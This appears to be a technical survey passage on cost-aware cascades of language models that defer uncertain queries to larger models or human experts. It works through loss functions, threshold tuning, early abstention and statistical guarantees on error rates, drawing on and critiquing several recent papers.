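In a cascade that ends with a person, a small model answers first, a larger model takes the queries on which the small one looks unreliable, and the person takes those that still look doubtful. The thresholds for deferral affect one another. For example, if the designer accepts less certain answers from the larger model, the person gets fewer queries but users get more wrong answers. Tuning the thresholds together requires a single measure of how well the cascade performs.

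### Pricing errors, computing and people together

Recent work uses a loss with three parts:

loss = E + α × C + β × H

E is the accepted-error rate, the share of all queries for which the cascade returns a wrong answer. C is the average computing cost per query, and H is the share of queries handed to a person. The weights α and β convert computing cost and hand-overs into equivalent errors. With β = 0.1, ten hand-overs count as much as one wrong answer.

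An operator who knows the prices can calculate both weights by dividing by the price of an error. If a wrong answer costs $50 and a hand-over costs $5, β is 5/50 = 0.1 and α is 1/50 = 0.02 per dollar of computing. Here are two cascades at those prices:

| | Wrong answers returned | Computing per query | Hand-overs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade A | 6% | $0.005 | 10% | 0.0701 |
| Cascade B | 4% | $0.010 | 25% | 0.0652 |

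Cascade B is better. If a hand-over cost $10, β would be 0.2 and A would be better, with a loss of 0.0801 against B's 0.0902. The cost of computing hardly affects either result. Even if every query went to the large model from the marking example, at $0.024 a call, computing would add only 0.0005 to the loss. Computing costs become important when an error costs about a dollar or when each query takes many calls.

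The weight β plays the same role as the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, so with β = 0.1 the last model should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. As in Chow's rule, the weight must also account for the person's mistakes, because the loss has no separate term for them.

Some designers set a required level of reliability, which spares the operator from having to weigh errors against cost. Hou, Park and colleagues describe a telecommunications system with a small model close to the user, a larger one in the cloud, and human experts as the last stage. They minimise the average processing cost while guaranteeing the chosen reliability.

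### A small model, a large model and an expert

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use the three-part loss to tune a cascade of two models and a human expert. In outline:

```
if the small model's answer has confidence above φ:
    return it if its uncertainty is below ξ₁; otherwise ask the expert
otherwise:
    run the large model
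    return its answer if its uncertainty is below ξ₂; otherwise ask the expert
```

Confidence and uncertainty both come from a P(True) check, which asks a model whether the proposed answer is correct and takes its probability for "yes" as the score. A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to about 100 answers of known correctness, converts this score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. That estimate is the confidence, and its standard deviation is the uncertainty.

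Either model can check the small model's answer. To compare the two options, Fanconi and van der Schaar used a measure from AutoMix, benefit per cost, which is the accuracy gained over the small model divided by the extra computing cost. Suppose the small model is right 50% of the time at a cost of 1, and the large model is right 80% of the time at a cost of 11. The large model alone gains 3 percentage points per unit of extra cost. A cascade that is right 68% of the time at a cost of 4 gains 6 points per unit, so its benefit per cost is 100% higher.

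The table shows this percentage for a cascade from Llama 1B to Llama 8B, with standard errors. The two ARC sets contain school science questions, and the other two contain medical exam questions.

| Checker | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |
| Llama 8B | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |

The small model's checks of its own answers gave no clear benefit on any dataset. Checks by the large model helped a lot on the science questions but not on the medical ones. The MedQA figure is +5.6% in the main text and −6.6% in the appendix, but neither differs clearly from zero. Averaging five checks by the large model gave gains of 98% and 15% on the two science sets, less than a single check gave on each.

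In this experiment, the system deferred queries at random, with a probability that depended on confidence. The figures therefore describe the quality of the check, not the performance of a tuned cascade.

A cascade from Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 7B showed the same pattern, with large gains on science and none on medicine. With Qwen 3B as the small model, every form of checking reduced the benefit per cost by 17% to 55% across the two medical sets. One likely reason is that the two models are closer in size, so using the small one saves less and the check uses up a larger share of the saving.

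A check by the large model is cheap only if reading costs much less than writing. Fanconi and van der Schaar priced output tokens at five times input tokens, and their models reasoned at length about short questions. In the marking example, the query has 2,000 input tokens and only 200 output tokens. The large model would have to read all 2,200 tokens to check the small model's answer, which would cost about $0.018, compared with $0.024 to answer the query itself. At a deferral rate of 20%, the cascade would save only about 5% compared with always using the large model, and above about 25% it would cost more.

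### Learning from the expert's answers

Each hand-over also gives the system a labelled example, because the expert's answer shows whether the model was right. Fanconi and van der Schaar used these labels to adjust the three thresholds while the system ran. They replaced each fixed threshold with a smooth curve during learning, for the same reason that learning to defer uses a substitute loss. They set β to 0.1 and updated the thresholds in batches of ten examples.

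On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, the cascade from Llama 1B to Llama 8B had a lower cumulative loss over 1,000 test questions than either model alone with hand-overs to a person. It showed no clear advantage on MedQA.

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The final version adds a fifth dataset, MMLU. The abstract of *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* reports an advantage over single models "in most cases", which agrees with three out of four. The van der Schaar Lab (2025) says in a summary that the system improved both accuracy and efficiency on general and medical questions, but this is too broad for the medical datasets, where checking brought no clear gain in benefit per cost.

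In all these experiments, the answer key stood in for the expert, so hand-overs never produced an error and every label was correct. A real expert's mistakes would affect the thresholds as well as the answers. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the handed-over queries and the expert on 87%, with independent errors. The expert would then agree with the model's right answers on only about 70% of the queries. A system that treats the expert as always right would estimate the model's accuracy at about 70% and hand over more queries than it should.

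The labels also cover only the queries the system hands over, so high-confidence mistakes go unnoticed. An operator can correct for this by sending the expert a small random sample of the answers the system would otherwise return.

### Is uncertainty the right reason to ask a person?

According to the paper's poster, the system seeks human input when confidence remains low. But the formula on the same poster uses the standard deviation instead, and it places no condition on the large model's confidence. A low standard deviation does not imply high confidence. Suppose that out of 400 past answers with a certain score, 200 were right. The chance of being right is then close to 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. This is below the experiment's initial limit of 0.05, so the system would return the next such answer. But returning it has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for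 a hand-over.

Logistic regression makes this problem less severe. If p is the estimated chance of being right and s is the uncertainty on the scale that the regression uses (log-odds), the standard deviation is roughly p × (1 − p) × s. This is largest when p is one half, so doubtful answers do tend to have a higher standard deviation. The table compares three answers before and after the system collects four times as much data, which cuts s from 0.3 to 0.15:

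| Chance of being right | Standard deviation at first | With four times the data | Best action when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.014 | 0.007 | Return |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.038 | Hand over |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.014 | Hand over |

With a limit of 0.05, the system at first hands the 50% answer to a person but returns the almost certainly wrong one. With more data, it returns all three. The extra data makes the system's estimates of the answers' quality more certain without improving the answers.

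Lowering the limit to 0.02 would give the right decisions at first, but it would later have to drop to 0.01. Learning during use could make these adjustments, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as the data grows. A limit of 90% on the chance of being right would work in both cases.

Fanconi and van der Schaar used the standard deviation for both the single models and the cascade, so their experiment doesn't show how the standard deviation compares with a limit on confidence. They suggest that future work examine other measures of uncertainty. The standard deviation is still useful because it is high for unfamiliar queries, where the estimated chance of being right could be badly wrong. A cautious operator could subtract it from the estimate before applying the limit. An estimate of 92% with a standard deviation of 4 points would count as 88%, and the query would go to the expert.

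### Accept, delegate or reject

In this cascade, a query on which the small model has low confidence always goes to the large model before anyone considers a hand-over. If the query is hopeless for both models, the operator pays for a call that changes nothing. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, had already proposed a way to avoid this. Each model in their chain estimates its chance of being right, p, and compares it with two thresholds, r and a:

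- if p is at least a, it accepts the query and returns its answer;
- if p is between r and a, it delegates the query to the next model;
- if p is below r, it rejects the query for the whole chain.

The last model can only accept or reject, so a chain of three models has five thresholds. In the experiments, rejected queries went unanswered and no person took part, but an operator could send those queries to a person.

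Zellinger and Thomson tried more than 50 million combinations of thresholds for a chain of Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They computed each combination's error rate by adding up the estimated probabilities of error for the accepted answers, so these estimates had to be well calibrated. The models' raw probabilities were mostly close to 1. Transforming each raw probability p to log(1/(1 − p)) spreads them out, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. For Llama 1B, a logistic regression fitted to just 50 labelled questions had a calibration error of 0.066 with this transformation and 0.111 without it.

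On MMLU, the chain cut the 405B model's error rate by 30% while rejecting 20% of the questions. The paper defines the error rate as a share of all questions, so rejecting 20% of them at random would already cut it by 20%. Among the questions the chain answered, the error rate fell by only about one-eighth (0.7/0.8 = 0.875).

The savings were larger. The chain matched the 405B model's trade-off between errors and rejections at an average price below $3 per million tokens, compared with $5 for the 405B model alone. Most of the savings came from using the smaller models for easier questions. To isolate the effect of early rejection, Zellinger and Thomson tested a chain from the 8B to the 70B model. Letting both models reject queries, rather than only the 70B model, cut the cost by 7% and the waiting time by 6%.

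An operator would probably not need all three models today. Bouchard found that chains using every model in a fixed order do worse than the best two-model cascades.

Zellinger and Thomson also found that a more accurate check can be less useful for deciding which answers to reject. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model that reasoned step by step before judging an answer was right 79% of the time, compared with 73% for one that judged immediately. But the reasoning pushed nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking the answers. The immediate judgements gave a smoother range of scores and worked better for abstention.

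### What early abstention gains

Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, tested the idea more widely, on 16 pairs of models and six benchmarks. They compared cascades in which either model may abstain with cascades in which only the large model may. To set the thresholds, they used a method from *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025). The method fits a statistical model of how the two confidence scores vary together, then searches for the thresholds with the lowest predicted loss. They repeated this for a range of weights on computing and abstention, and averaged the results.

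Early abstention lowered the three-part loss by 2.2% on average. Computing costs fell by 13.0% and wrong answers by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1 percentage points, from about 18% of queries to 22%. If a person answers the queries on which the cascade abstains, that person's workload grows by more than a fifth.

Early abstention reduces errors because the cascades answer fewer queries. Averaged over all the tests, the cascades without it answered 819 of every 1,000 queries and got 137 wrong. With it, they answered 779 and got 130 wrong. The selective risk was 16.7% in both cases, so the answers were no more reliable. Leaving the computing savings aside, avoiding about seven errors is worth 40 more abstentions only if a hand-over is less than about one-sixth as bad as an error.

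The gains were also uneven. On XSum, a news summarisation benchmark, the loss fell by 7.3%, and without XSum the average improvement would be 1.2%. The largest single gain, 24.3%, came on XSum with a cascade from Llama 1B to Llama 405B. That cascade abstained on 49% of the articles instead of 17%, and its computing cost fell by 47%. An operator with enough staff to summarise one article in six would need enough for about half of them.

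On TriviaQA, early abstention raised the loss by 2.0%, and by 16.9% for the cascade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4o. The loss fell in 71 of the 96 combinations of models and benchmarks and rose in the other 25. The increases must come from imperfect tuning, because the designer can avoid any harm by setting the additional threshold so low that the small model never abstains. Zellinger and colleagues had only about 300 examples for each cascade, and the better models make few mistakes on TriviaQA, so there was little evidence about where to put the threshold. An operator should test early abstention on separate queries and turn it off if it doesn't help.

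### When to skip the large model

Early abstention uses the small model's low confidence to predict that the large model would abstain too. This can work because the same queries tend to be hard for different models. In an illustration by Zellinger and colleagues, worked out here for 1,000 queries, the large model would abstain on 300. The small model abstains early on 75, made up of 60 of those 300 and 15 that the large model would have answered. If the small model costs a tenth as much, skipping those 75 large-model calls cuts the cost by 6.75%, while the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

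The three-part loss shows when this is a good exchange. Let c be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors. Let s be the chance that the large model would be confident enough to answer, and e the error rate among those answers. Once the small model has run:

expected cost of handing over now = β

expected cost of trying the large model first = c + s × e + (1 − s) × β

Handing over at once is cheaper when

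c > s × (β − e)

The right-hand side is the expected saving from trying the large model. For example, if β is 0.1, s is 0.2 and e is 0.04, the saving is 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.04) = 0.012 errors. If a call costs $0.024 and an error costs $1, c is 0.024, which is more than the saving, so the system should hand over at once. If an error costs $50, c is about 0.0005, so the system should try the large model. The gains in the experiments were also concentrated where the weight on computing was high and the weight on abstention was low.

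When a cascade ends with a person, whether to send the small model's doubtful queries to a large model first depends mainly on what the person costs compared with a model call. Burleigh's raters cost about 3.4 cents per decision. If β is 0.1, an error costs 34 cents. Suppose the large model is wrong on 3% of the answers it returns. Each answer then saves 3.4 cents of a rater's time but adds 1.0 cent in expected errors, for a net saving of 2.4 cents, which is the price of the call. The large model would break even only if it answered every query it received, so the small model should pass its doubtful queries directly to the raters.

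A specialist who costs $10 per query changes the result. With the same β and error rate, each answer from the large model saves $7, while the call still costs 2.4 cents. Calling the large model therefore saves money if it can answer at least one in 290 of the queries on which the small model is very unsure. At these prices, skipping the large model and going straight to the specialist makes sense only when the delay from the extra call matters or the query is almost certainly beyond both models.

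Early hand-overs can also increase the total waiting time. Suppose a system receives 40 queries an hour and one reviewer can clear 10. By the queueing formula from the previous section, raising the hand-over rate from 18.1% to 22.1% increases the average time per handed-over query from 22 minutes to 52. Skipping the large model saves only a few seconds. The fixed weights in the experiments don't capture this added delay.

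When people are expensive or overloaded, it may be better to spend more on models before handing a query over. In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues argue that cascades often escalate ambiguous queries too early because a single model is underconfident. In their system, several agents discuss an uncertain query before it goes to a larger model or an expert. At the specialist's price, ten extra calls per query, costing 2.4 cents each, would pay for themselves if they resolved one query in 29.

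## Statistical guarantees on the error rate

Designers choose the thresholds for cascades and selective systems using queries with known answers, and a threshold that did well on those queries can do worse on new ones. Suppose a system accepts 20 test answers and gets one of them wrong, so the observed error rate is 5%. If the true rate were 15%, the system would make no more than one error in 20 answers about 18% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, because the one with the best test result probably did well partly by luck.

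An operator who wants to promise a maximum error rate needs a calibration set of labelled queries that were not used to build the model or its confidence score. The operator also needs a calculation that accounts for chance variation in that set. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method for image classifiers uses both.

### Choosing a threshold step by step

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply this idea to language models. The operator sets a limit α on selective risk and an acceptable chance δ of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit. The operator also fixes a list of K candidate thresholds in advance. The method then has three steps:

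1. For each threshold, count the calibration answers it accepts, n, and the wrong ones among them, w.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.
3. Choose the most permissive threshold with a bound of at most α. If there is none, report that the limit is unattainable.

Dong and Shinnou offer two bounds. The first is a simple formula:

Hoeffding bound = w/n + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

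The second, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is usually tighter. It is the true error rate at which w or fewer errors in n answers would have probability δ/K.

Here is an example with 200 calibration queries, four thresholds and δ = 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
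| 0.80 | 120 | 7 | 5.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| none | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 25.5% | 21.6% |

If the limit is 10%, only the 0.90 threshold passes with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the system then answers about 40% of queries. At 0.80, the observed error rate is well within the limit, but 120 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. The strictest threshold produces no errors but fails because it accepts only 40 answers. No threshold passes with the Hoeffding bound.

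Each of the four bounds has at most a 1.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. The operator can therefore look at all four results before choosing.

Increasing the calibration set to 2,000 queries, with the same error rates, would lower the Clopper–Pearson bound at 0.80 from 12.6% to 7.5% and allow the system to answer 60% of queries instead of 40%.

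A guarantee also requires a minimum amount of data. For a single threshold with no errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 5% and 25 accepted answers, the bound is 11.3%, which is too high to support a 10% limit even though every answer was right. A 10% limit requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, and a 1% limit requires 299. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found this effect when they calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions with a 10% limit. The system answered none of the test questions when calibrated with 25 labelled questions, 27.7% with 50, and 70.4% with 500.

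Dividing δ by K makes each test much stricter when there are hundreds of candidate thresholds. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which checks the thresholds in a fixed order, uses the full δ for each, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the Clopper–Pearson bounds become 7.2% at 0.95, 7.7% at 0.90 and 10.7% at 0.80, so the search stops at 0.80 and keeps 0.90. The search can't begin at a threshold that accepts only one answer, because that threshold always fails. *I-CALM* therefore searches from several starting points, divides δ among them, and stops each search at its first failure.

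Dong and Shinnou justify using the full δ at every threshold in their experiments by citing fixed-sequence testing. But their algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and continues after failures, so neither their theorem nor fixed-sequence testing applies to it.

The measured error rates were just below the limits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B gets 21.2% of all questions wrong. With a 10% limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 76.6% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. With a 5% limit, it answered 57.2% and got 4.3% of those wrong.

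Vicuna 13B, a weaker model, had no passing threshold for the 5% limit in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, its average error rate was 5.5%. The missing correction may have contributed, but some excess would also be possible under a valid guarantee, because a split without a threshold counts as a success. With δ at 5%, about 5 splits in 100 may produce a threshold with an error rate above the limit, and those could be more than a third of the 14 that produced any threshold.

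The bound covers only what the grading rule counts as an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, and by that rule Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on only 12.5% of all questions. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on TriviaQA with a 20% limit on the error rate, and it could answer only about 35% of the questions, even with a permissive method of choosing the threshold. Dong and Shinnou's lenient grading probably explains much of the difference.

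### Errors per answer and errors per query

Selective risk and the accepted-error rate can be far apart. If a system accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 of them wrong, its selective risk is 20% but its accepted-error rate is 2%. In general:

accepted-error rate = coverage × selective risk

A system can meet a limit on the accepted-error rate, the share of all queries that it answers wrongly, by answering very few queries. Even a model that is wrong 40% of the time meets a 2% limit if it answers a random 5% of queries. People who rely on individual answers need a limit on selective risk, the error rate among answered queries. A limit on the accepted-error rate suits an operator who wants to cap the total number of mistakes, but it should come with a minimum coverage.

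The accepted-error rate is easier to control mathematically than the selective risk, because accepting one more answer never lowers it but can lower the selective risk if the answer is right. A cascade's accepted-error rate is also the sum of its stages' rates, because at most one stage accepts each query. If the first model's accepted errors amount to 3% of all queries and the second model's to 2%, the cascade's accepted-error rate is 5%.

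### An error budget for each stage

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this addition to certify a cascade one stage at a time. The operator chooses a total risk budget, and the method divides it among the stages. It tries up to eight divisions, based on the models' prices, the number of queries reaching each stage and each stage's error rate. For each division, it looks for thresholds that keep every stage within its budget. It then picks the candidate with the lowest cost per right answer on a second set of data.

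The thresholds are now final, and each stage faces a check on its own, unused set of queries. The whole cascade runs on all n queries in that set. Let m be the number of queries that this stage accepts and gets wrong. The stage passes if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the stage's budget

The added 1 counts the next query as an error. Suppose there are 99 calibration queries and one future query. If the check passes with m errors among the calibration queries, then all 100 queries contain at most m + 1 errors, which is within the budget. The future query is equally likely to be any of the 100, so on average its chance of being an error is also within the budget.

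If any stage fails, the operator uses a fallback system chosen in advance instead of the cascade.

Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 14B, whose relative prices were 1, 1.67 and 4.76. The total error budget was 45%. On MMLU, the first stage had an error budget of 26.3% and accepted 81 wrong answers on its 318 certification queries. Adding one to both counts gives 82/319 = 25.7%, which is within the budget, so the stage passed. The other stages passed with 12.9% and 2.1%.

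The table compares the certified cascade with a cascade that had to pass only one check, on its total error, and with two of the models used alone. Costs are relative to a simple confidence-based baseline on the same dataset.

| System | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: cost | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: cost | HellaSwag: accuracy | HellaSwag: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check for each stage | 83.3% | 1.29 | 75.3% | 1.11 | 65.0% | 1.11 |
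| One check on the total | 82.0% | 1.20 | 74.7% | 1.12 | 63.0% | 1.59 |
| GLM-4 9B alone | 85.0% | 1.10 | 86.7% | 1.05 | 69.3% | 1.07 |
| Qwen3 14B alone | 88.3% | 3.14 | 91.7% | 3.00 | 75.0% | 3.06 |

The cascade with a check for each stage had accepted-error rates of 16.7% on MMLU, 23.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 35.0% on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). These rates were 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower than with one check on the total. Each test set had 300 queries, so the gains in accuracy were only two to six answers. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three datasets, so an operator with these models would have no reason to run the cascade.

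A budget of 0.45 allows the cascade to accept wrong answers on almost half of all queries. The smallest model was wrong on 25.3% of MMLU queries, so it would have met that limit by answering every one. The smallest budgets at which the cascade passed were 0.35 on MMLU, 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.40 on HellaSwag, which are still far too high for most uses. Sun and colleagues reported 0.45 because both certified cascades passed at that level on all three datasets. They note that the guarantee applies only to a budget fixed before seeing which budgets pass.

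Checking each stage separately shows which one causes a failure, but it can also reject a cascade whose total is acceptable. On GSM8K with a total budget of 25%, the three stages' figures added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage's figure was 3.12% against a budget of 3.07%. One fewer error in that stage would have changed the result.

### The answers outside the guarantee

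When every stage rejects a query, this cascade returns whichever existing answer has the highest confidence instead of abstaining. Under the guarantee, that answer doesn't count as an error, even if it is wrong. Suppose the stages accept 40 of 100 queries and get 2 wrong, and the system returns fallback answers to the other 60 and gets 25 wrong. The accepted-error rate is 2% (2 of 100), but users receive wrong answers to 27% of their queries.

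This made little difference in the experiment, because only three GSM8K queries, and none on the other datasets, reached the fallback. The published rates imply that all three fallback answers were wrong. Stricter thresholds would make the problem worse, since the stages would reject more queries. An operator can avoid it by abstaining on those queries or sending them to a person, though the guarantee doesn't cover the person's mistakes either.

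*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) proposes a different bound with the same gap. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times. The system keeps every option whose share of the answers reaches a cutoff, and it returns an answer only if one option remains. If a model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, a cutoff of 50% leaves only A, so the system returns A. A cutoff of 20% leaves A and B, so the query goes to the next model. Calibration sets each model's cutoff so that the remaining options include the right one with probability at least 1 − α.

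With K models, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is then at most K × α. An operator who wants to keep that chance to at most 10% with two models would set α to 5%. The bound doesn't cover the last model's answer when several options, or none, remain. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues on MMLU, 13.7% of queries ended that way. Conformal Cascade was right on 85.0% of the queries and their own method on 83.3%, but Conformal Cascade's repeated sampling made it almost 18 times as expensive.

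### When future queries differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration queries and future queries are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Random draws from one unchanging stream of queries satisfy this assumption, but last year's queries may not be exchangeable with next year's.

Even the MMLU experiment of Sun and colleagues looks doubtful in this respect. The figures for the three stages added up to 40.6% on the certification data, but the accepted-error rate on the test data was 16.7%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two sets of questions probably differed, perhaps in their mix of subjects. The test questions were easier in this case, but harder ones could have pushed the error rate above the limit.

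Salem and colleagues calibrated three models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. The calibration was meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% in at least 95% of trials (δ = 5%), but Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could exaggerate the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 31% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%.

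Even when the questions did not change, the two models exceeded the limit in 11% and 9% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for the set's size. A more likely cause is that they chose the most permissive of 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them. Random variation in the test sets would also have added some violations.

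**Changes to the model or prompt.** With a new model version or prompt, the same answers can get different scores. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of its accepted answers were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. They also recommend recalibrating after any change in numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save money.

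The same problem affects filters that remove doubtful claims from longer answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested such filters with calibration claims from a different source and found them not robust. Some scoring methods kept their accuracy, but the filters then kept far fewer correct claims.

**Users who adapt.** Customers who learn that a help desk sends vague messages to a person may start writing vague messages. The threshold has then changed the queries it applies to. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so strict that it causes no loss and loosen it in steps. After each step they collect new labelled data. They allow the next step only if

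observed loss + allowance for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ α

The last term is a margin for people's reactions. Suppose the observed loss at the proposed threshold is 6%, the sampling allowance is 2 points and τ is 0.5. Loosening the threshold by 0.03 adds 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.5 points. The total is 9.5%, which is acceptable if the limit is 10%. The method works only if τ is larger than the true strength of the reaction, which the operator usually has to guess. Li and colleagues tested it on predicting loan defaults, not on language models.

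A bound that covers human experts' answers as well as the models' can also fail if the experts' accuracy changes over a working day. The operator can tell when to recalibrate by regularly checking a random sample of recent answers.

### Averages, subgroups and single queries

Even when exchangeability holds, a guarantee may cover only an average. Dong and Shinnou's theorem limits the chance that the operator's chosen threshold gives an error rate above the limit. Sun and colleagues' guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If half of those sets led to an error rate of 5% and the other half to 15%, the average would meet a 10% limit, but half of all operators would have an error rate above it.

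Even the average selective risk is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues examined an earlier method, by some of the same researchers, that chose the most permissive threshold at which (w + 1)/n was at most α. This rule resembles the check that Sun and colleagues use, but selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the most permissive threshold that passes may have passed by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with 25 calibration examples and a 20% limit in which the rule gives an average selective risk of 20.8%.

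The corrected method starts from a strict threshold certified on separate data and loosens it by a limited amount. It can be very cautious. With a 20% limit on the error rate, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions and got 7.8% of those wrong. It could have answered nearly all the questions with an error rate of 16.0%. The older *Learn then Test* method, which controls the chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, allowed more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

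A guarantee on the error rate across all users can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 5% of a system's 900 English answers and 50% of its 100 Portuguese answers are wrong, its overall error rate is 9.5%. In the experiments of Salem and colleagues, when a single threshold was used for everyone, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit for at least one difficulty group in most trials.

They therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each group and divided δ among the groups. When the mix of questions stayed the same, neither Qwen nor Llama exceeded the overall limit in any of 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. A single threshold set to answer equally few questions protected the groups about as well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions. With separate thresholds, however, the operator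 doesn't have to guess how many fewer to answer. Each group needs enough labelled examples of its own, which are hard to get for rare topics and languages.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that a useful guarantee for every single query is impossible without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a precise version of this result for methods that return a set of possible answers. Suppose queries vary so much that none ever repeats, and the set must contain the right answer with 90% probability for each query, whatever the data look like. Then every possible answer, however absurd, must have at least a 90% chance of being in the set. The calibration data contain no example of the same query, so there is no basis for ruling out any answer without assuming that similar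 queries have similar answers.

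## Cascades, human deferral and selective prediction compared

Selective prediction, model cascades and human deferral all follow from one rule: a system should pass a query on when the expected loss from answering it exceeds the expected loss from the alternative. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Let c be the price of the alternative, measured in errors, and e the chance that the alternative also ends in a wrong answer. The system should pass the query on when

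1 − p > c + e

The three approaches differ only in the right-hand side. With p₂ for the larger model's chance of being right on the query and q for the person's:

| Approach | c | e | Pass the query on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | d, the cost of an unanswered query | 0, since nobody answers | p < 1 − d |
| Model cascade | price of the larger model's call | 1 − p₂ | p₂ − p > c |
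| Human deferral | the person's fee and the delay | 1 − q | q − p > c |

The first row is Chow's rule, the second is the best rule for a two-model cascade, and the third minimises the learning-to-defer loss. With several alternatives, the system computes c + e for each and compares the lowest sum with 1 − p.

Researchers worked out these rules separately and connected them later. Mao describes abstention as deferral to a single expert at a constant cost, and Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) make the same connection in *Who Should Predict?*. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that the loss for a two-model cascade is a special case of the learning-to-defer loss, with the larger model as the expert. Choosing among many models is a newer problem, and according to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), earlier theory covered only two classifiers.

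In selective prediction, the right-hand side is the same for every query, so the system only has to estimate p. The same is true when the system defers to a person or a larger model with a steady error rate. If consulting a reviewer counts as 0.1 errors per query and the reviewer gets 5% of every kind of query wrong, the sum is always 0.15, and the best possible rule is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below 85%. If the reviewer is instead right on 99% of billing questions and 70% of legal ones, the best threshold is 89% for billing and 60% for legal, so the system has to predict the reviewer's errors as well as the model's.

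### Which methods carry over

The same confidence score can be used in all three settings, because all three rules contain p, but the threshold has to be tuned for each setting because it depends on the alternative. An operator has to retune a threshold set for abstention after hiring reviewers, and has to retune a cascade's threshold after replacing the larger model, even if the small model is unchanged. A score's good test result in one setting only partly applies to another. Selective prediction needs a score that ranks the small model's own answers well, but a score can do that by finding queries that are hard for every model, which is little use in a cascade.

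A deferral rule that predicts the gap in accuracy between two answerers can work whether the second is a larger model or a person, but its value depends on its inputs. Bouchard's rules of this kind improved the accuracy of two-model cascades by up to 2.67 percentage points over rules that predicted only whether the small model was right, when the input was a numerical summary of the prompt and response. The improvement was at most 0.58 points when the input was token probabilities. This is likely because the small model's token probabilities contain little information about another answerer's strengths, while the text of the query indicates its subject. People's strengths also vary by subject, so a rule for deferring to people should probably take the query itself as an input.

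A cascade's deferral rule is trained on the larger model's answers and a human deferral rule on people's answers, so the training data for one doesn't transfer to the other. Both rules need new answers when the larger model or the team of people changes. A selective system needs only its own model's answers and the correct answers.

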